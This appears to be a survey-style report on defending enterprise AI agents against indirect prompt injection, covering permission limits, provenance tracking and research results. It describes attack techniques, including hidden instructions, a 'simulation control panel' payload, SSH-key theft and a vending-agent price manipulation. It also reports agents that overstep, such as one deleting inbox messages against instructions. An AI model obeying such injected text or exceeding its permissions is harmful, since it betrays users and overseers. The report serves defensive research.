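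Anthropic's models have improved too. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the company's June 2026 system card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but described the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so the gains were uneven.

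The most encouraging result came from an informal challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an agent and trick it into revealing a secret (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules telling it never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. However, many people probably tried similar ideas, so the challenge covered fewer kinds of attack than the total suggests. The rules also named what the attackers were after. Willison concluded that the labs' training seems to make injections much harder, but still advised against using an agent where a successful injection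 could do irreversible damage.

Opus 4.6 did far worse in another setting, according to figures from Anthropic's system card reported by VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes. A company can't apply one number for a model to all its agents, because the same model may be very safe when it reads email and much less safe when it clicks through web pages.

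### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers had largely stopped testing against such attackers. Many published defences had been tested only against old attacks written for other models, or against automatic searches that ignored the defence's design.

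Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, each with a method suited to it. In all their automated methods, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. In some versions, a language model rewrites the candidates, and in others it also learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand in an online contest.

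The original reports on most of the 12 defences gave attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks beat these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. One successful payload presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not stop this attack, because the agent was still trying to carry out that request.

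Three of the 12 defences, including a version of SecAlign, relied on training. Their developers had trained them on a mixture of attacks, hoping that the resistance would carry over to new ones. None of the 12 was robust. This is strong evidence against claims based on fixed tests, but it does not show that OpenAI's method must fail. The three trained defences learned from attacks generated with set procedures, whereas GPT-Red keeps changing its attacks in response to the defenders. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers as much computing power as they needed, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They did not try to measure how much computing power that would take.

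Some evaluators now test models with adaptive attacks. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes a method from a study of 14 models that uses such attacks and isolates one variable at a time. Isolating variables would help to explain results like those for Opus 4.6, whose best and worst scores came from tests that differed in setting, tools and reasoning mode.

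OpenAI accepts much of the objection. It wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which also persist because the people behind them change their methods. But it argues that an imperfect defence can still be worth having, because if each new model takes more time and skill to attack, fewer attackers will succeed. OpenAI also believes it can find attacks before outsiders do and respond to them, because its own attacker can read the target's private reasoning and use far more computing power than most criminals have.

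Training can work in the long run only if developers can exhaust the supply of effective attacks, or at least make new ones rare. The evidence is mixed. Training has almost eliminated some kinds of attack, and success rates have fallen with each generation of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI also reports that further training of its attacker has kept producing new attacks that work against existing models. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose at a roughly steady rate as attempts accumulated. The rise should have slowed if competitors had been running out of ideas.

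Making attacks harder to develop may also achieve less where many agents share files. If a payload that took a week to write works on a hundred agents that read the same folder, the attacker has spent a hundred times less effort per agent than if it had worked on only one. Attackers can also practise in private. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated copy of the agent in charge. GPT-Red refined its attacks on the copy and then used them on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order another item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker who wants to poison a company's documents could buy the commercial assistant the company uses and practise on that, although they would not know the company's own instructions to its agents.

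### Whether agents fail together

A company's agents often run on the same model with similar instructions, so a payload that hijacks one may hijack the rest. If failures were independent, a payload that worked 1% of the time would hijack about one in every hundred agents that read it. If failures were perfectly linked, it would hijack all of them 1% of the time and none the rest of the time. The average is the same, but linked failures could do the company much more damage at once.

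The Gray Swan results suggest that failures are linked across agents that use the same model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, both on the models they had originally beaten and on others. Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model succeeded against the same model again at least half the time, whereas an average attempt against Opus 4.5 had succeeded only 0.5% of the time. An attack that has beaten one Opus 4.5 agent is therefore roughly a hundred times more likely to beat another than an untested attack is. The reruns also show that the link is imperfect. Models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time under identical conditions.

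The figures for repeated attempts on Opus 4.6 suggest something similar. A single attempt through the graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, more than a fifth of cases still had no successful attack, although independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly have produced one within about 25 tries. Some situations must therefore have been easy to attack and others very hard, and most attempts in the same situation must have had the same result. A company's agents that have similar tasks and tools are likely to be vulnerable or safe together.

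Agents in a company differ in their users, tools and requests, and these differences could stop an attack that works on one agent from working on another. They did not protect the models in the competition from the most versatile attack, a text that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. A single competitor submitted 63 nearly identical versions of it, which between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. However, Chang and colleagues' payload for stealing SSH keys worked far more often against a team of GPT-4o agents than against a single one, though they had reworded it for the team. The way a company arranges its agents can therefore matter a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

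None of these studies tested one unchanged document on a large group of agents with different users and permissions. The reruns used the same conversation each time, so they probably overstate how correlated failures would be across a company's agents. How much this correlation adds to the worst case can be calculated as part of estimating the blast radius.

### Whether mixing models helps

A company might run its agents on models from several vendors so that one poisoned file cannot hijack them all, just as farmers plant several varieties of a crop so that one disease cannot destroy the whole harvest. This works only if the models have different weaknesses, and the competition results suggest that they share many.

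Attacks transferred more easily from resistant models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, though they did well against other weak models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a basic flaw in how models follow instructions to beat a well-trained model, and that other models share this flaw. Attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks that no longer work on better-trained ones.

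Suppose a company runs all its agents on Opus 4.5 and moves half of them to Qwen3 VL for variety. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Many of the attacks were developed by competitors against weaker models, which exaggerates the gap, but the company would still be exposed to many more payloads. It would hope that some payloads that beat Opus 4.5 would fail on Qwen3 VL. But those payloads worked on the other models about as often as attacks on Claude and GPT models worked when repeated on their original targets. Another vendor's model therefore offered little more protection against the strongest attacks than a second copy of the same model.

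This conclusion rests on only 44 attacks and on models from 2025. Competitors could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. An experiment from June 2026 found more variation. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, researchers ran two automatic attack methods on 80 pairs of tasks, and both the attacks' success and their transfer depended strongly on the model.

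Failures across vendors can also happen without any adaptation. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex the same algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The PDF contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the file's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. The test shows two vendors' products responding to the same hidden text in the same way. It reveals little about whether either would have followed a dangerous instruction, because it used one harmless file and solving an extra algebra problem is reasonable in a quiz.

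Mixing models makes most sense when they are similarly resistant and the company's main worry is losing all its agents at once. It makes less sense against theft, because a single hijacked agent with the right permissions may be enough. A company that has to use several models would do better to give the most resistant one to the agents with the widest permissions. In the competition, attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time.

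Companies often choose weaker models to save money, even when they buy from a single vendor. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, repeats a research blog's reading of OpenAI's figures, which puts resistance to indirect injection at 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If Astra took the same test, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna about 20 times as often. A company might reasonably give a simple job like a nightly report to the cheapest model available, but in the earlier example the agent that writes the report can also write to Finance.

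## The view that each agent's authority must be limited

A company can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. In the earlier example, the reporting agent can write anywhere in Finance. If it could only add one file a night to a reports folder, a payload could make it file a false report but not alter the accounts, however weak its model was.

Supporters of this view assume that some agent will eventually obey a poisoned document, and they try to limit the damage when it does. McKerchar compares this to a change about ten years ago, when corporate security teams stopped trying to prevent every malicious program from running. They assumed that some would get in, so they divided networks and restricted accounts to keep an intruder from getting far.

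Shared files strengthen the case for limiting each agent's authority, because every agent that reads a poisoned file gives the attack another chance to succeed, and an attack that works on one agent tends to work on others running the same model. Permission checks don't have this weakness, because ordinary software carries them out without interpreting the document. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent with no tool for contacting outsiders cannot send them documents, whatever an attacker writes.

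### Credentials for one task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes how to set such limits. Each agent has its own identity, distinct from any employee's. When an employee gives it a task, the system creates a token that records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The document store or payment system checks the credential before acting.

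If the finance director's assistant had credentials only for summarising project notes, it could read Projects for a few minutes but could not open Finance or email anyone outside. A payload in Projects could still distort the summary.

OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the model's input, since an agent cannot reveal a password it has never seen. McKerchar describes a stricter setup, where a separate program holds the credential and makes the network request in a fixed format. The agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, so a payload cannot redirect the request and its credential to an attacker's server.

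OpenAI wants independent approval for tasks that come close to actions that could do serious harm. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the system should stop and ask someone, because renewal commits the company to a contract and nobody gave the agent that job.

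The software around the model has to enforce this approval, because an instruction to ask first is just more text in the model's input. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

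Approving only the last step also leaves the earlier ones unprotected. If an agent reads customer records and drafts a reply, a reviewer can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and may have another way to pass on what it read, as Copilot Cowork did.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

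- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because [C] includes changing things as well as sending data out. The reporting agent in the example passes Willison's test but fails Meta's, because it reads the contractor's files, works inside Finance and writes there.

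For example, an assistant might summarise the Projects folder every week and email the summary to whoever needs it. The folder contains confidential supplier prices, and the contractor can write to it, so this assistant would have all three properties.

The company could remove [A] by letting the assistant read only files that employees wrote. This would keep the contractor's payload from reaching the model, unless an employee pasted the contractor's text into their own file. But the summary would omit the contractor's progress notes, which may be the main thing people want to know.

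Removing [B] would mean giving the assistant access only to a copy of the folder without the prices and other confidential material. It could then write to anyone, but its summaries could not include costs. A hijacked assistant could still send people a phishing link from a company address.

Restricting [C] would probably disrupt the work least. The assistant could send mail only to a fixed list of project members, or it could write a draft for someone to check and send. This would slow the company a little, and the assistant couldn't add a new recipient by itself. The list must exclude the contractor, or the attacker becomes an approved recipient. The company also has to stop the summary from loading outside images, the route that GeminiJack used.

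Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But the rule applies to one session at a time, and two agents that each follow it can still break it together by passing text through a shared folder. Meta also warns that the rule does not prevent less serious results, such as false statements in an answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

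### Tests of task-scoped permissions

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, distinguishes between a model choosing a forbidden action and a service carrying it out, which most tests count as one event. The experiment ran five small models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After the agent had read an injection, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted that same request under four kinds of authorisation. One used a valid credential with no limits on actions or resources. The other three permitted only the actions and resources that the task needed.

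With the broad credential, the services carried out 1,649 harmful requests. These made up 8.9% of decisions for the most resistant model and 37.8% for the least resistant. Under the three narrow arrangements, the services carried out none, although the models had made the same choices. The narrow permissions blocked no legitimate requests. After a refusal, the agents continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the task correctly.

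As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, any working permission check should produce a result of zero. Each task's permissions in the experiment were also supplied by hand, which no company could do for every request its employees type. A real system needs some other way to decide which permissions a task requires.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, gave that job to a language model. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The model first writes a rule that lets the agent find Alice's email and nothing else. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model may propose allowing that too. A separate program, which uses formal logic rather than a language model,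 compares each proposal with the existing rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but changes that add permissions need approval.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injections planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though the researchers automatically approved every addition to the rules to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each addition, no attack succeeded.

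In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), developers instead write the rules for each application in advance. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the system rejects a recipient who appears only in untrusted text. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 33.2% to zero for an agent running on GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% for one on GPT-4o. The attacks that still succeeded either aimed only to make the agent give a false answer, which no check on tools can prevent, or used gaps in the rules. The researchers ran each test once and did not test attackers who adapt. An adaptive attacker would have to find a gap in the rules, though, not just word the payload more persuasively.

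Long conversations create another problem because agents save space by replacing earlier parts with a summary, where an attacker's bank account number can appear as if it were an ordinary fact. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested two programs that generate permissions from such summaries. The programs allowed the attacker's account in 91% and 59% of cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it. A system should therefore keep the user's original request and base permissions on it.

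An agent can cause harm even when its permissions are set correctly. In a pilot, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

### A limit on delegated authority

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, and each transfer could give more software access to sensitive files. Muruaga proves that, under certain rules, the possible damage cannot grow as authority passes from one agent to the next.

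The chain starts with a person, p₀, who gives a task to agent p₁, which may give part of it to p₂, and so on. Each has a scope S, which lists the permitted resources, actions and classes of data, along with any forbidden combinations of actions. The session also has a budget with six ceilings. They cover the length of the chain, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, work that crosses between domains, and computing cost. Only the blast-radius ceiling, written β_max, appears in the definition:

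BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

The set R(S(pᵢ)) contains the resources that agent pᵢ may use. The company gives every resource r a score from 0 to 1, blast(r), for how much harm its misuse could do. β_consumed is the part of the budget already spent. The maximal blast radius is the set of resources that an agent is permitted to use and whose scores fit within the remaining budget.

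Suppose the ceiling is 0.8, accessing Projects uses 0.2, and accessing Finance uses 0.7. A coordinating agent reads Projects, which leaves 0.6, and then delegates to a second agent. The second agent cannot access Finance, even if its scope includes that folder, because only 0.6 remains.

The theorem is that BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁) for every link, so an agent can never reach a resource that its delegator could not. The proof has two parts, one for scope and one for budget. An agent's scope is the overlap between its delegator's scope and what its own role allows, so it contains nothing outside the delegator's scope. Its budget ceiling is no higher than its delegator's, and everything already spent counts against it, so it cannot have more left. Any resource within the agent's scope and remaining budget must therefore also have been within its delegator's.

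New agents must inherit the spending, because if each started with a full budget, the second agent in the example could open Finance. The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same all the way down the chain, and it is only as informative as the scores the company assigns.

For shared documents, the theorem's main limit is that it covers only one chain. Suppose 40 employees ask their own assistants about a topic, and all 40 assistants retrieve the contractor's file. That starts 40 chains, each with a different person's permissions and a full budget. The theorem holds for each chain, but it doesn't limit the number of chains or their combined budget. The attacker can try to use every resource that any of the 40 can reach, and each new reader can add more.

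Muruaga explicitly excludes attackers who operate across sessions from the threat model. As expected, a test attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao likewise let agents delegate permissions only within a session, and leave persistent memory and work across sessions to future research.

Within a session, Muruaga's system also blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. To test the system without relying on the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo's four areas, 75% to 100% of data thefts succeeded without the system and none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

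These results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Attacks that did direct harm through a single permitted action were harder to stop, and 60.4% of the direct-harm cases succeeded even with the full list.

### Approval fatigue

The most common objection to human approval is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence that people stop reading. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared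 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had no real projects at stake, which may have made them less careful, but that does not explain why refusals were less common later in a session.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, some to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

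A shared document makes careless approval more dangerous. Suppose a payload hijacks 50 assistants, and each asks its user to approve the same harmful action. If each user independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But any of the 50 users might also notice the attack and report it.

Supporters of limits reply that companies should ask for approval less often. McKerchar advises approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking people only about rare, irreversible ones. In tests of Progent, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although many of the rejected plans may have been merely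 unhelpful. Approving a plan protects against a poisoned document only if the software holds the agent to the plan.

Yan tested whether people limit an agent better by setting rules in advance, when they have time to think, than by approving each action separately. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven, and people who wrote rules first blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. The rule writers had set 81% of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then they usually said yes. None of the seven actions came from an attacker, and some people may have been happy to buy the $12 travel insurance, so the study is better evidence about how people use such rules than about how well they would resist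 an attack.

Anthropic now uses an automatic reviewer for most of these decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But it relies on a trained classifier, so it can fail against an unfamiliar attack just as the agent can. Even after Anthropic improved it, the reviewer missed 7% of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research helped design. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

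### Lost usefulness

Tight limits also stop agents from doing legitimate work. McKerchar notes that trial projects have failed because companies restricted their agents so much that the agents achieved nothing. A fixed list of permitted websites, for example, prevents an agent from doing open-ended research.

In Muruaga's tests on AgentDojo, limiting authority reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved important actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. With approvals, completion barely fell for travel tasks but fell by 13 points for Slack tasks. When there was no attack, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found smaller drops of 7.2 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 points with GPT-4o. In the same GPT-4o tests, their system completed 78% of tasks and Progent completed 68%, because Progent's generated rules often rejected details that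 its model had not predicted.

Better rules can recover some of this loss. An agent that learns why a system refused its request can often find a permitted way to continue. OpenAI suggests starting each agent with a narrow, clearly defined purpose and expanding its access once the limits have proved effective. It also warns that controls which obstruct ordinary work push employees towards less supervised tools.

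Some of the loss is unavoidable, however. An agent asked to do whatever Alice's email says has to take directions from a document. If the system never grants extra permissions based on a document, the agent can't do the job. If it asks the user each time, approval fatigue returns. Strict limits therefore suit predictable jobs, such as the nightly report, much better than they suit a general assistant.

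### Permissions that accumulate

Limits also weaken as people make exceptions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking permission. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules covered anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A rule written to save time on one task stays in force for every later one. Access can also grow without anyone adding a rule, as when an update lets a tool write files it could previously only read.

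The usual reply is to make permissions expire. OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanent ones, and wants someone to review a tool's new abilities before agents can use them. AgentCap's permissions can expire within seconds, and Progent's rules cannot expand without approval. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest standing rules. The drawback of expiry is that people receive more requests to renew permissions.

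In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) object that even a recent permission may be out of date, because an agent becomes less trustworthy when it reads hostile text. They prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. A permission check does not need to make that prediction, because it only has to assess each request when it arrives. Their practical objection, that an assistant can use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to search for password-reset links, is harder to answer. They propose allowing an action only if trust in the agent's current state exceeds the action's risk by a set margin.

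Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a simple form of this idea. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after a refused request or other anomaly. After two anomalies, the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer write. After three, it is 0.27 and the system isolates the agent. But each agent has its own score, so a payload that fails three times against one agent can start again with the next. The software would have to know which text came from the contractor to restrict an agent as soon as it opens the contractor's file.

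## The view that systems must track where text came from

The finance director's assistant can send email outside the company because the director sometimes asks it to. If the instruction comes from the contractor's payload instead, the mail server still sends the email, because it receives the same kind of message from the same account. Permissions define what an agent may do, but not whose instruction it is following. Supporters of a third approach want software to record where every piece of text came from and to prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

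*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent fetching a web page, which is usually harmless but leaks data if the web address contains something confidential. A system that tracks origins can allow the harmless request and block the leak, whereas a fixed list of permitted sites has to allow both or block both. Tracking origins also suits shared files, because the restriction follows the text. If 40 assistants open the contractor's report, all 40 are blocked from acting on it, however persuasive the payload is and even if nobody has noticed the attack.

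### Labels and how they combine

Computer scientists call this method information-flow control. It is much older than language models. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* cites work on it from 1976. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps: label the data, carry the labels along as the agent uses the data, and check them before each tool call.

Every piece of text gets two labels. The trust label, or integrity label, records whether the text came from a trusted source. The secrecy label, or confidentiality label, records who may read it.

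When an agent mixes texts, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this operation as ⊔. If T means trusted and U means untrusted, then T ⊔ U = U. For secrecy, suppose that A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. Then

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C},

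so a summary of both documents may go only to B and C. A trust label can also be a list, in this case of everyone who could have written the text. Those lists grow when texts are mixed, because anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the result.

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its input, since nobody can reliably determine which passages influenced the output. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule allows an important action, such as sending an email, only if the agent chose it based on trusted text alone. Another allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

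A company can require an action to satisfy both rules or just one. If one is enough, the director can deliberately send a confidential file to an outside lawyer, because a request based only on trusted text cannot result from an injection.

### A poisoned file with labels attached

Suppose the director asks for a summary of the week's notes in Projects. The contractor's report contains a payload that tells the assistant to open the company's accounts and email them to a stranger, and the model obeys. The software updates the labels on the assistant's input as follows:

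| What the assistant does | Trust | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the director's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Reads the analyst's note | Trusted | Director, analyst |
| Reads the contractor's report | Untrusted | Director, analyst |
| Opens the accounts in Finance | Untrusted | Director |
| Tries to email the stranger | Refused | |

The email breaks both rules. The policy treats a reply to the user as harmless, so the director still gets the summary, but the payload may have put false statements in it. The software must also treat any outside image in the reply as a message to the public, or the accounts could leak by the route GeminiJack used.

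These rules are too strict if the director also wants the summary emailed to the analyst. By then the assistant has read the contractor's report, so the software would refuse that email too. Willison proposed a way round this in 2023, which uses two models. A planner can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The task then runs like this:

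1. The planner reads the director's request and asks for the notes.
2. The software stores the contractor's report in a variable, a named container, and shows the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents. The software puts the summary in another variable.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the analyst's address and the name of the variable that holds the summary.

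The software can send the email because only trusted text determined the tool and the recipient. The payload may have distorted the summary, but it could not change who receives it.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds an agent around this separation. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL replaces the usual agent loop with a custom Python interpreter. The agent writes a structured plan, and the interpreter runs it, records where each value came from and checks the rules at every tool call. Adding CaMeL to an existing agent requires rebuilding the software that runs the agent.

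In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 53% of tasks with GPT-4o and 48% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 79% and 73% for undefended agents. It also took about nine times as long as an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, it completed none. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own defence, so they had less reason to tune it well, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

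FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less from the planner. It puts text in a variable only if reading it would make the labels on the planner's input more restrictive, so the planner can still see trusted details such as an email's date. It can also restrict the quarantined model's answers, for example to yes or no. If the director asks for a meeting whenever the contractor's report requests one, the planner has to learn whether the report does so. An attacker could then cause an unwanted meeting, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to email the accounts.

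On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent running on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its rule checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. However, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if the benchmark placed an attack in it, and a company does not know in advance where attackers will write. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but the test did not measure how often a company would label its data correctly.

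Tracking where text came from made the agents considerably less useful. When there was no attack, the basic agent completed 75% of office tasks and 93% of Slack tasks. Adding labels and checks reduced those figures to 37% and 20%, and FIDES raised them to 59% and 48%. Better models may recover more, because they make fewer mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. But some failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

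### Comparing provenance with authorization

Wang, Li and Tian's own defence, AuthGraph, lets the agent read untrusted text and then checks where the details of each tool call came from. A separate planner, given only the user's request and the list of tools, draws up an authorization graph of the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important detail. Another model builds a graph of what the agent did, and a checker compares the two.

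In the paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has hidden a false flight code in a hotel listing. The authorization graph requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the false code in those search results, so it blocks the booking. A check only on which tools the agent used would have allowed the booking, because the user did ask for a flight.

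With GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while task completion fell only from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and completion from 53% to 51%. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on sources, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 18% of the time.

AuthGraph gives up some certainty to achieve this, because it relies on a language model to judge unclear cases, such as whether an unexpected tool call is a reasonable extra step, and the model can make mistakes. AuthGraph also accepts a false value if it comes from the expected source. If the contractor maintains the file of suppliers' bank details, AuthGraph would accept a fraudulent account number in that file. It also covers only one agent at a time, so it does not track text that one agent passes to another.

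*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside text away from the main agent. For each tool call, the main agent starts a temporary worker, which reads the result and returns only values in a format fixed beforehand. Ordinary software checks the format. This is meant to stop injected instructions from staying in the main agent's input, where they could influence each later decision. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, injections that arrived with the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those that arrived with the second.

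AgentSys reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.78%. Isolation alone lowered it to 2.19%, and extra checks accounted for the rest of the reduction. Agents using AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% completed by undefended agents. On another benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks still succeeded. As with AuthGraph, a correctly formatted value can still be false.

### Enforcement in the operating system

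Agents that run commands on a computer are harder to check, because a single command may open hundreds of files and start other programs. Two systems from 2026 therefore monitor commands through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or network connections.

Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, compares these requests with the task the user set. It stops only the offending process and tells the agent what it blocked, so the agent can try another way. Rewording a payload does not hide the file access or network connection it causes. Administrators can add Argus to an existing agent without changing its code. In tests with four models, Argus blocked between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and preserved about 97% to 98% of the agents' usefulness on harmless tasks. The 61% block rate is probably due to the difficulty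 of inferring from an English sentence which files a task requires.

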